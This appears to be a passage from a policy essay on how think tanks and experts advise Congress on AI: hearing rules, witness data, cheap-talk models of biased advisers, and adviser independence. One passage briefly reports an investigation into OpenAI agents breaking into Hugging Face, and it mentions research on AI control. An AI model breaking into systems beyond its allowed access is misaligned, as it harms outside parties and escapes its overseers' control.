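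The right probably matters most as a threat in those negotiations, because the extra day has limits. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), the committee does not have to subpoena a minority witness who refuses to come, and it can stop testimony that strays from the announced subject. A chair who announces a hearing on what state AI laws cost small companies can therefore keep the minority's witnesses from discussing other subjects.

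### The written statement and the disclosure form

Witnesses usually send the committee a written statement before the hearing. Each committee sets its own deadline, such as two days ahead, according to a guide for members by the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011). The statement is a researcher's best chance to give detailed evidence. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) has more than 40 footnotes and sets out a three-part plan for preempting state AI laws. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, had a few minutes to explain it aloud.

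Since the mid-1990s, the House has required witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a list of their recent federal grants and contracts. This "truth in testimony" rule is meant to help members evaluate a witness's views. The House has since extended it to cover payments from foreign governments and positions, such as director or adviser, in any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

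The House disclosure rule does not require witnesses to disclose private donations, so a think tank researcher can testify about AI companies without listing what those companies gave the think tank. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees. Members can ask a witness about funding, but that uses up their questioning time.

### Five minutes each

The transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) is a good example of an ordinary hearing. A subcommittee under Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, met on 17 September 2025 to discuss the future of AI. It had invited three witnesses:

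- Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies
- Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation
- Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, whom the transcript labels "Minority Witness"

Mace and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Shontel Brown, made opening statements. The witnesses then took an oath and spoke for up to five minutes each. A light in front of them turned green when they began, yellow after four minutes and red after five. Six of the subcommittee's ten members attended, and the hearing took 78 minutes.

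House rules give each committee member five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. In practice, a member usually gets five minutes for the whole panel, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. A committee can also let chosen members or staff ask questions for up to 30 minutes a side. Mace added a second round, so members who stayed had ten minutes each.

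Such short turns leave little time for complicated answers. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked for a yes or no on several questions, including whether China was using AI to manipulate its people. When Turner Lee tried to return to an earlier question, he stopped her because he was short of time. McGuire also told Hammond that he had predicted the "singularity", a point at which AI systems can build their own successors, for 2026. Hammond had called that date "a pretty aggressive expectation" and said that something like it would happen this decade, but nobody corrected McGuire.

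Witnesses and interest groups can supply questions for members to ask. The House Rules Committee Democrats' guide says these questions can offer insights an average member might miss, despite the risk of looking "scripted by lobbyists". It also recommends asking one witness about another's written testimony, to start a debate between them.

Members can send witnesses written questions after the hearing, which is a natural way to get answers the witnesses did not have ready. Mace gave members five legislative days, which are roughly days on which the House meets. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, had asked Fabrizio which specific rules her association wanted in a national framework, and she offered to get back to him. But the transcript lists only one set of written questions, from Brown to Turner Lee, the witness on her own side.

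Committees generally publish hearing transcripts, though they do not have to print them. Think tanks also reuse testimony. The R Street Institute, for example, summarized Thierer's appearance in its *Testimony in Review* for readers unlikely to read the transcript.

### Lies and subpoenas

Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath outside investigations, according to an older guide by the Congressional Research Service. The House Oversight Committee has its own rule on oaths, which is why Mace's witnesses took one. A sworn witness who wilfully states something important that they do not believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years.

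Lying without an oath can also be a crime. A separate law forbids knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government, with the same maximum sentence in most cases. In Congress, it covers administrative matters and any "investigation or review" by a committee, so it is unclear whether it covers an ordinary hearing on a bill. Neither law punishes an honest mistake. Both would be very hard to apply to a forecast about AI, because prosecutors would have to prove that the witness did not believe the forecast.

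A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. Committees differ on whether the chair can issue one alone, according to another Congressional Research Service guide. Wilfully ignoring a subpoena, or refusing to answer a relevant question, is contempt of Congress, punishable by one month to one year in prison. Witnesses can still refuse to incriminate themselves. To start a criminal case, the House or Senate refers the matter to the Justice Department. Its prosecutors decide in practice whether to charge anyone, so the threat of prosecution may do little to deter the president's allies.

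Committees seldom need to subpoena think-tank researchers, who are usually glad to testify. Subpoena power matters more for obtaining information that researchers cannot get themselves. For example, a committee can demand a company's internal safety tests, and an outside expert can then help the committee's members understand them.

### Briefings, roundtables and letters

Testimony is the most visible way to advise Congress, but much advice reaches it in other forms.

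| Form of advice | Who can take part | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Anyone the committee invites | Usually a transcript and written statement, plus a disclosure form in the House |
| Private briefing | Anyone an office agrees to meet | Usually nothing |
| Roundtable | Anyone the organiser invites | Sometimes a video or summary |
| Letter for the hearing record | Anyone who finds a member willing to submit it | The letter, or at least its title |
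| Comment to a federal agency | Anyone | Usually the full text |

In a private briefing, an aide can ask basic questions without embarrassment and the adviser can admit to being unsure. But nobody who disagrees with the adviser is there to object. A roundtable brings several advisers together without a hearing's formal rules. Senator Chuck Schumer held nine roundtables on AI in 2023, which he called Insight Forums and closed to the public.

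The easiest way for an uninvited group to get its views into a hearing's record is to submit a letter. *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the transcript of a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 18 September 2025, lists letters from a privacy regulator in California, a civil rights coalition and a group that represents start-ups. It also lists a statement from Bria AI, itself an AI company, opposing a ban on state AI laws. Nobody could question the writers at the hearing, and members may well not have read what they sent.

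### Who testified between 1960 and 2018

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, assembled the largest record of congressional witnesses so far, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the witnesses by employer or affiliation into 18 types, some of which this table combines.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
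| Companies, trade associations and farm groups | 17.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% |
| Other non-profits | 7.5% |
| Everyone else | 12.3% |

Business supplied about twice as many witnesses as think tanks and universities. The study combines think tanks and universities into one category, which made up 8.45% of witnesses, so the share for think tanks alone must be smaller. Some advocacy groups that do research are probably counted among the other non-profits. The combined share for think tanks and universities has risen gradually, but that does not necessarily mean they receive more invitations, because around five times as many people testified in the late 1970s as do now.

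Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical the testimony was. They define analytical testimony as falsifiable statements about policy, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. At the 17 September hearing, Fabrizio began with a personal experience, describing how AI helps her organise her children's school pickups. Hammond said that AI agents might be eight to 14 months away from completing tasks that take a person a full working day. He based this on METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can perform doubles roughly every four to seven months, so others could check both the trend and the forecast.

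There were too many statements to classify by hand, so the researchers counted words. They listed 134 word stems and symbols that often appear in analysis, such as "data", "cost", "percent" and the dollar sign. They calculated the share of each witness's words that matched the list, using transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and witnesses from think tanks and universities scored highest after the researchers adjusted for the committee, the issue and other features of the hearing. Private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, federal officials used about 32 more words from the list than private citizens did.

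To check this measure, two student assistants compared pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical one in each. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.6 with the word counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare large groups of witnesses but not to judge a single one. One of the highest-scoring statements, "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", contains no analysis. The measure also doesn't test whether claims are true, so a false statistic scores as high as a correct one.

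### When think tanks get more of the seats

To study when committees turn to people who can supply analysis, Ban and colleagues used only House hearings on legislation, where think tanks and universities averaged 9.3% of the witnesses. They compared hearings that considered a specific bill with those that did not, adjusting for the committee, the broad issue and the two-year Congress.

| Affiliation | Average share | Change when there is a bill |
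|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 34.8% | −7.6 points |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 points |
| Companies | 8.1% | −1.6 points |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 points |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 points |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 points |

Their explanation is that a chair without a bill is still learning, while a chair with one wants to know who will support it. If so, think tanks would have their best opportunity before anyone has committed to a text. This is plausible, but chairs do not attach bills to hearings at random. A subject that is ready for a bill may differ from one that isn't, even if both count as "technology".

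Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Hearings on a bill have about two more witnesses on average, and many more from Congress itself. If the number of witnesses rises from nine to eleven, and the share from think tanks and universities falls from 10% to 8%, their average number stays at about 0.9. On these figures, chairs with a bill seem to add other witnesses without dropping the researchers.

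Ban and colleagues also found that under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities was 2.15 percentage points higher and the share from federal agencies was 2.6 points lower. They argue that a majority opposed to the president distrusts the president's officials and looks for expertise elsewhere. As evidence, they show that the drop in agency witnesses was concentrated on issues the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches.

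The two-point increase for think tanks is less certain than it looks. The researchers adjusted for who was president, so the estimate depends on presidents who served both while their own party controlled the House and while the other party did. Between 1960 and 2018 there were only three, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and each began with his own party in control and later lost it. Think tanks and universities were slowly gaining share anyway, so some of the increase may reflect that trend.

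The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 gave the researchers something closer to an experiment. The House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology had relied on the office most, requesting 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one. If the closure affected who testified, witness lists should have changed more on the two committees that used the office most than on the others.

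In committees that lost their own experts, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell relative to other committees, by 4.6 percentage points in the first Congress after the closure, 1.7 in the next and 3.7 in the one after that. This may be surprising, since a committee without its own experts might have invited more from outside. The average share before the closure was 7.3%, and Ban and colleagues describe the fall as "at least" 24%, based on the smallest of the three drops.

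That wording is too strong. Within the margin of error, the smallest fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3.4 points, nearly half of the original share. The affected group has only two committees, so anything else that happened to them in 1995 could also have produced the result. Congress cut staff on all committees that year, and a committee with many technical hearings may have suffered more from losing the people who find and prepare witnesses.

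Still, none of the three estimates suggests that outside experts filled the gap. The office's staff had helped committees find scientists and judge competing claims, and without them committees probably found it harder to know whom to call. If so, a new technology office in Congress would help think tanks, because its staff would know which outside research was worth a committee's time.

### The Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024

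The most prominent early hearings on AI were a series of six called "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was its chair. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that the technology industry used them to shape how senators think about AI. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. Her own appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses:

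| Leach's description | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The eight included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, but also the heads of three small companies who spoke about election deepfakes. The witnesses with two labels included Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, professors who have often criticised AI companies' behaviour. "Overwhelmingly" is therefore an exaggeration, but companies and trade associations, including those in the media, did supply more than half of the witnesses, against 17% in Ban and colleagues' data. Academics and think-tank researchers made up about a third, also a large share. No federal officials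 testified, although they are normally the largest group.

Leach identifies three ideas that she says the industry supplied and senators adopted:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases.
- Its development is inevitable, so trying to slow it is pointless.
- American companies are building AI that serves the country's values, and heavy regulation would help China. She calls this "AI nationalism".

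She shows that people expressed all three. She also gives an example of a caveat being dropped between hearings. At the first hearing, Altman said AI tools might "one day" help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's evidence that the ideas came from the industry is much weaker. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach pairs this with a nearly identical remark by William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also quotes Rijul Gupta, an executive, warning against China's approach to regulation, but he appeared at the fifth hearing, and Senator Chris Coons had made his remarks about China's values and American democracy at the first. The largest claim about benefits, that human-level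 AI could be worth $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

Leach's method could not have settled the question of influence. She read the hearings, marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She worked alone, reported no counts, and looked from the start for ideas that favoured the industry. To measure influence, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand, or at least who said what first and how often.

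These ideas also probably did not prevent the senators from considering strong rules. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause, but in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI models to get a licence from a new oversight body, which suggests he did not think regulation was futile.

### Opposed witnesses on state AI laws

House committees relied heavily on think tanks and universities for witnesses at several AI hearings in 2025. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*, list the witnesses for a hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, lists those for one on AI regulation. The table adds the two September hearings.

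| Hearing in 2025 | Think tanks and universities | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | R Street, CSIS, New York University, Institute for Progress | None |
| 21 May | AI Now Institute, R Street | US Chamber of Commerce, the investment firm General Catalyst |
| 17 September | Foundation for American Innovation, Brookings | Consumer Technology Association |
| 18 September | Stimson Center, University of Texas, R Street, Washington University | None |

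Twelve of the 15 witnesses came from think tanks or universities, and Thierer testified at three of the four hearings. These hearings are not a fair sample of the year, since a Senate committee heard from Altman and other executives that May. But they show how much a committee can depend on a few familiar people. A researcher who explains things clearly and holds a predictable position is a safe choice for busy staff.

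Committees often invite witnesses who disagree. In September, witnesses disagreed over whether Congress should override state AI laws. On 17 September, Fabrizio asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing them. She said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many of them conflicting, and that small companies could not cope with so many different rules. Turner Lee said that a pause would threaten states' rights and the public interest, because the states were protecting people while Congress had not acted.

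A different subcommittee held the next day's hearing. Its chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, wanted a light national approach and said that several bills would probably be marked up next. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat, warned that overriding state AI laws could also remove people's right to sue under judge-made law when a product harms them. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* reports that the experts gave mixed answers.

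At that hearing, Thierer argued mainly that if a large state like California regulates how companies build AI models, companies everywhere have to comply, so states that prefer lighter rules cannot have them. He therefore wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and leave the models' safety to federal agencies. He quoted three Democratic governors who had worried about a patchwork of state rules. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025) instead praises a Republican, the attorney general of Texas, for a settlement over deceptive claims about medical AI. It also cites a similar case against a student lender in Massachusetts.

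The two positions overlap, because Thierer would still let states use general laws to punish harmful uses of AI after the fact. Turner Lee's settlements seem to be examples of this, so they are good evidence against barring all state action but poor evidence against Thierer's plan. The harder question is whether states should also be able to require audits or safety measures before anyone gets hurt. Thierer and Turner Lee testified on different days to different committees, so members could not question them about this together.

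Inviting witnesses who disagree does not guarantee that members will test their claims better. On 17 September no member asked Fabrizio to name two state laws that conflict, or asked Turner Lee to respond to the case for a pause. Turner Lee eventually defended the states in reply to a question about China. Fabrizio told Mace that companies could not compete with "a thousand different potential laws" to comply with, although companies have to comply only with laws that have been enacted. In her opening statement, Turner Lee had given the more useful figure of just over a hundred measures enacted in 38 states. The next morning Issa opened his own hearing by saying that all fifty states had put some form of AI regulation in place.

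## When a lawmaker can rely on an expert with a stake in the answer

Kinsey Fabrizio asked members of Congress for a pause on state AI laws that would bind the companies her association represents. The members had good reason to discount what she told them, but they could not simply ignore her, because those companies probably know better than anyone what the laws cost them. Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much an expert with a stake in a decision can credibly tell the person who makes it.

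### Why nobody believes an exact answer

Suppose a committee must decide how many days a frontier developer has to report a serious incident. The committee wants to set the right number, which depends on how long an investigation takes and could be anything from 0 to 30. A witness from a developer knows that number but wants the deadline to be three days longer. The witness can claim anything without penalty, and nobody can check the claim. Economists call such statements "cheap talk".

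Suppose the committee believed whatever number it heard. If the right answer were 12 days, the witness would say 15. The committee can work this out, so it would subtract three days. The witness would then say 18, the committee would subtract six, and so on. The committee therefore can't rely on any exact number the witness gives, even though the two sides are only three days apart.

A committee can still rely on a vague answer. Suppose the witness can say only "short", meaning under nine days, or "long", meaning nine to 30, and the committee picks the middle of the range it hears, 4.5 or 19.5 days. If the right answer is six days, the witness wants nine, which is closer to 4.5 than to 19.5, so the witness truthfully says "short". If the right answer is 12, the witness wants 15 and truthfully says "long". The witness would still like to exaggerate by three days, but the only lie available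 would shift the committee's choice by 15 days, which is too much.

The dividing line can't be in the middle of the scale. If it were at 15 days, the committee would pick 7.5 days after hearing "short" and 22.5 after hearing "long". A witness who knew that the answer was 13 would want 16, which is closer to 22.5, and would lie by saying "long". "Short" therefore has to cover a narrower range than "long", so the committee learns more when the advice goes against the witness's interest.

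### The same model in symbols

The truth, θ, is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The lawmaker chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)². The expert loses (a − θ − b)², so the expert wants the action to be θ + b. The number b, which is above zero, measures the conflict of interest. On the 30-day scale, an expert who wants three extra days has b = 0.1.

In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the expert in effect reports only which of a limited number of intervals contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem was correct and they supplied a sound proof.

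The lawmaker responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. An expert who knows that θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals has to be indifferent between the two midpoints, so θ + b must be halfway between them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, turns this condition into a rule for the boundaries:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the scale when

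Nℓ + 4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Because ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.02, that expression is 0.8 for five messages and 1.2 for six, so the expert can send at most five, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. With b = 0.1, the expert can send at most two, with the boundary at 0.3, or nine days on the committee's scale. If b is 0.25 or more, meaning the expert wants at least seven and a half extra days, even two messages are impossible and nothing the expert says is informative.

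To measure how good the advice is, take the squared distance between the lawmaker's choice and the truth and average it over all possible truths. Within an interval of length ℓ the average is ℓ²/12. Over all N intervals it comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the error we would get with equal intervals, and the second is the extra error from unequal intervals.

N is only an upper limit, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the lawmaker ignores everything the expert says, the expert therefore has no reason to choose words carefully, and the lawmaker is right to ignore them. Theorists usually assume that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, partly because both prefer it. The expert's average loss equals the lawmaker's plus b², so vagueness hurts the expert too. With b = 0.1, the expert loses about 0.041 on average, but would lose only 0.01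 if the lawmaker knew the truth.

### An insider against an outsider

The table compares these two insiders with two unbiased outsiders who know less. One outsider knows only which half of the scale contains the truth, and the other knows which quarter. The last column gives each result as a typical error in days (30 times the square root of the expected squared error).

| Adviser | Expected squared error | Typical error |
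|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 8.7 days |
| Insider with b = 0.1 | 0.031 | 5.3 days |
| Unbiased outsider who knows the half | 0.021 | 4.3 days |
| Insider with b = 0.02 | 0.0065 | 2.4 days |
| Unbiased outsider who knows the quarter | 0.0052 | 2.2 days |

An outsider who knows only which half of the range contains the answer is a better adviser than an insider with a bias of b = 0.1, but a worse one than an insider with b = 0.02. The outsider and the insider are equally good when b is about 0.066, or two days.

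This comparison is only an illustration, because nobody has measured b for a real company or how much of the scale a real think tank can see. The insider in the model knows the truth exactly, whereas AI companies are often unsure what their own systems will do. The model also leaves out the funders and convictions an outsider may have.

The lawmaker in the model also knows b. In a real hearing members have to guess it, and the House disclosure form leaves out private donations. This matters especially for think tanks, because an unbiased adviser is useful only to someone who believes the adviser is unbiased. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes earlier work on a lawmaker who is unsure of the expert's bias. In the equilibria that work found, experts who wanted exactly what the lawmaker wanted could convey the precise truth only when the true value was low. In the deadline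 example, members would believe a think tank they suspect of favouring the companies if it recommended five days, but not if it recommended 25.

The model also contains an argument for self-regulation. If the committee lets a witness with b = 0.1 set the deadline, it will always be three days too long, which makes the squared error 0.01. That is less than a third of the error from the same witness's advice, and half the error from the outsider who knows only the half. The error is smaller because a witness who doesn't have to persuade anyone can use everything they know. Wolitzky shows that the committee does best by letting the witness choose any deadline up to a cap, here 27 days, which reduces the error to 0.0087.

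Letting an expert witness set a deadline, up to a cap, works only if the witness's bias is small. If the witness wanted ten extra days, the committee would do less damage by guessing the deadline itself. The cap also has to hold, and a voluntary commitment that a company writes for itself has no such cap.

An honest go-between helps much less. Blume and colleagues found that random errors in transmission can improve advice, because a lawmaker who suspects an error responds less extremely to a low message, and so closer to the way the expert wants. With b = 0.1 and an error in one message in 126, the expected squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. No mediator could do better in this case, so a congressional office that only passed on what companies told it would add very little.

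### Experts who want opposite things

Committees often invite opposed witnesses, and theory supports the practice. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. They found that consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Intuitively, a campaigner who wants a short deadline has good reason to expose a company that exaggerates how much time it needs, while a second company would let the exaggeration stand.

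Krishna and Morgan found that even opposed experts don't reveal everything in one round, and that full revelation may require a longer debate in which they can rebut each other. Under this model, the committee that heard Fabrizio and Nicol Turner Lee probably wasted much of the benefit of inviting both, since it never had them answer each other's main claims.

The result about experts on the same side assumes that both know the same thing, but OpenAI and Google each know most about their own systems. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl studied experts who each hold a different piece of the truth, where the pieces depend on one another. The experts' cheap talk conveyed nothing to a single listener but could convey everything to several. A second company may therefore be worth hearing, especially when a whole committee is listening.

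A committee could punish disagreement by asking both experts at the same time and threatening to adopt a rule they both hate if their answers differ. In theory this can produce the full truth, but it depends on the experts never making honest mistakes, and people who study AI disagree honestly all the time. Wolitzky explains that when the policy options lie on a single scale, no equilibrium reveals everything once each expert has even a small chance of being misinformed and their biases are large enough.

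*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when a decision has at least two dimensions, two experts can generally reveal the whole truth between them, however biased they are. Suppose a bill sets a reporting deadline and the size of grants for university research on AI safety. A developer wants a longer deadline but has no stake in the grants, while a professor wants bigger grants but has no stake in the deadline. The committee should ask the professor about the deadline and the developer about the grants. If both experts have a stake in both questions, the committee has to combine their answers so that each expert can affect only the trade-offs where they gain nothing by lying.

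There are two obstacles to using this in Congress. First, the professor has to know how long a company's investigations take, but people without a stake in a question often know little about it. Second, the experts' biases must not lie along the same line. On preemption they often do, because one side wants more state regulation on nearly every point and the other wants less, so adding questions to the hearing doesn't help. Wolitzky adds that full revelation can fail when the range of possible truths has limits, and thinks partial revelation is more realistic.

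### Claims that a lawmaker can check

So far the witness could say anything. Now suppose the developer keeps a log of how long its investigations took, which it can show to the committee or withhold but cannot forge. Suppose too that the developer always wants a longer deadline, no matter how long its investigations actually take.

If the committee sees no log, it might assume the average, 15 days. Developers whose logs support more than 15 days would then produce them. Knowing this, the committee would take silence to mean less than 15 days, or 7.5 on average. Developers whose logs support between 7.5 and 15 days would then produce theirs too. The argument repeats until only the developers with the lowest numbers have a reason to stay silent, so the committee can learn the truth from a single, heavily biased witness.

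*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) argues that a decision maker may be able to rely on interested parties without competition between them if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. Competition generally isn't enough to make up for a lack of sophistication or knowledge, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

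Congress often doesn't meet the first of these conditions. A member who doesn't know that a company ran a test can't conclude anything from its failure to mention the results. Vivek Chilukuri complained that governments often don't know what to ask. Independent experts can help even if they don't know the answer. They seldom see a company's records without its permission, but they can tell a committee which records the company ought to have. The committee can then ask for those records or treat their absence as a bad sign.

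Much of what witnesses tell Congress about AI cannot be checked in time. Turner Lee's count of enacted state laws can be checked in an afternoon, but a prediction that a rule will harm innovation is harder to check. CSIS couldn't settle one such prediction, about the chip controls, even with two years of data on their effects.

### Penalties for deception

An expert who pays a price for misleading people has less reason to do it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) includes a simple version of this idea. The expert always wants a higher number but bears a cost that grows with the gap between what the lawmaker comes to believe and what the expert believes. In the notation above, the expert's payoff is

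a − (e/2)(a − θ)²

where e is the size of the penalty. This payoff is highest when a = θ + 1/e, so the expert behaves exactly like one in Crawford and Sobel's model with b = 1/e. In the deadline example, a penalty of 10 allows two messages and a penalty of 50 allows five. A penalty of 4 or less achieves nothing, which suggests that a weak sanction against misleading testimony may be no better than none.

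A penalty can instead attach to the false statement itself, whatever the listener ends up believing, as in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Blume and colleagues describe a related result, in which experts who face a penalty for lying can reveal everything if the quantity they report has no upper limit. They exaggerate, but an experienced listener knows how much to discount their claims. An aide who has heard many company briefings may therefore learn a lot from an exaggerated one, while a new member who takes it literally is deceived. If the quantity has an upper limit, experts near it run out of room to exaggerate, and their claims become hard to tell apart.

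The legal penalties for lying to Congress barely apply to forecasts, so the main penalty for a misleading forecast is probably a lost reputation. That loss hurts a researcher who depends on future invitations more than a chief executive whom committees will want to hear from anyway.

Some advisers may also be honest when it doesn't benefit them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models that have a stake in the advice they give and compares them with N from Crawford and Sobel's model. An adviser that conveys more than N distinct messages reveals more than self-interest can explain in that model.

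### What committees want from a hearing

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the lawmaker wants only to make the decision that fits the facts. Ban and colleagues suggested, in explaining whom committees invite, that a chair who already has a bill may want support for it. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* includes this motive in its model of how chairs choose witnesses by letting a chair gain politically from inviting an advocate. If no testimony could change the chair's position, the witness's knowledge is of no use to the chair, though it may be useful to other people.

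The most important of those people may be the members who are not on the committee. In *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) note that committee members often don't appear persuaded by what they hear, which had led scholars to doubt that hearings inform anyone. They treat the committee as the expert and the full chamber as the decision maker. If hearings take effort and have some informative content of their own, even a committee with extreme views can tell the chamber something useful. The chamber can also learn from whether the committee holds a hearing at all. A committee that always wants strict AI rules would gladly claim that they are needed, but it has less reason to spend weeks on a hearing if it expects the evidence to be weak.

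In *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a committee holds a hearing to show a federal agency that the committee is determined enough to pass a bill overruling it. The agency may then offer a compromise. This can work even if the committee learns nothing from the witnesses. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies, which may change a practice voluntarily if they think a law is coming.

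Evidence on whether political theatre prevents learning is mixed. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande used the judgement of congressional staff to rate how informative and how confrontational exchanges between members and witnesses were. Members of the president's party were less confrontational, but their exchanges were neither more nor less informative, so a hostile questioner can apparently get as much information from a witness as a friendly one. However, that study concerned oversight of federal agencies, and information that comes out in a hearing may not change anyone's mind. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) are more pessimistic. They studied almost 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that committees had rapidly become worse at obtaining "good" information on some issues, though the change was much smaller on others.

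Hearings are also public, whereas Crawford and Sobel's expert speaks to one person. A chief executive who tells senators that a model is too weak to need regulation also tells investors that it is weak. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, showed that an expert with two audiences can sometimes be credible in public when neither audience would believe the same expert in private. But a safety researcher might describe a serious flaw to a trusted aide and refuse to do so in front of anyone who could exploit it. Goltsman and Pavlov found that a mixture of public and private messages can convey more than either alone, so a committee has reason to question the same expert in both settings.

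## What independence from AI companies means

Members of Congress usually have to guess how biased an adviser is, so they look for advisers who are independent of the AI companies. Most think tanks say they are independent, but an adviser can be independent of a company in one way and not in another. A company can influence an adviser through money, career prospects, access to information or control over what the adviser may publish.

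### Four tests

Money is the most familiar of the four. A researcher who depends on a company's grants has an obvious reason to please it. A researcher funded by a foundation whose wealth consists of the company's shares can have a similar reason, even if nobody at the company knows about the grant.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has funding that is fairly independent of AI companies. In November 2025 it received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But Redwood depended on OpenAI for facts when OpenAI brought it in with the evaluator METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that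 investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. No outsider could have done that without OpenAI's permission.

Careers are harder to judge, because a CV doesn't show which jobs a person hopes to get. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes almost seven years at the grant-maker, where he came to lead a team that studied the stakes of advanced AI. He then took a job at Anthropic, helping to design the character of its Claude models. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and later joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. These moves don't make their earlier work wrong, but an official who read Carlsmith's research in 2022 could not have known that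 he would later join a developer, and Carlsmith may not have known either.

An adviser who takes no company money and wants no company job may still know only what companies choose to publish. For example, the CSIS study of chip controls relied partly on what executives told investors.

Finally, a company may be able to stop an adviser from publishing, or make it expensive. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Former employees who did sign such a promise were no longer on OpenAI's payroll but still weren't free to criticise it. In a milder case, Carlsmith wrote in his farewell post that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. This gave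 both a chance to ask for changes, though not a veto.

### RAND and the executive order of 2023

The RAND Corporation helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to give the government information about their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on that section in particular. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts could be true, since a recommendation can come in the form of a draft.

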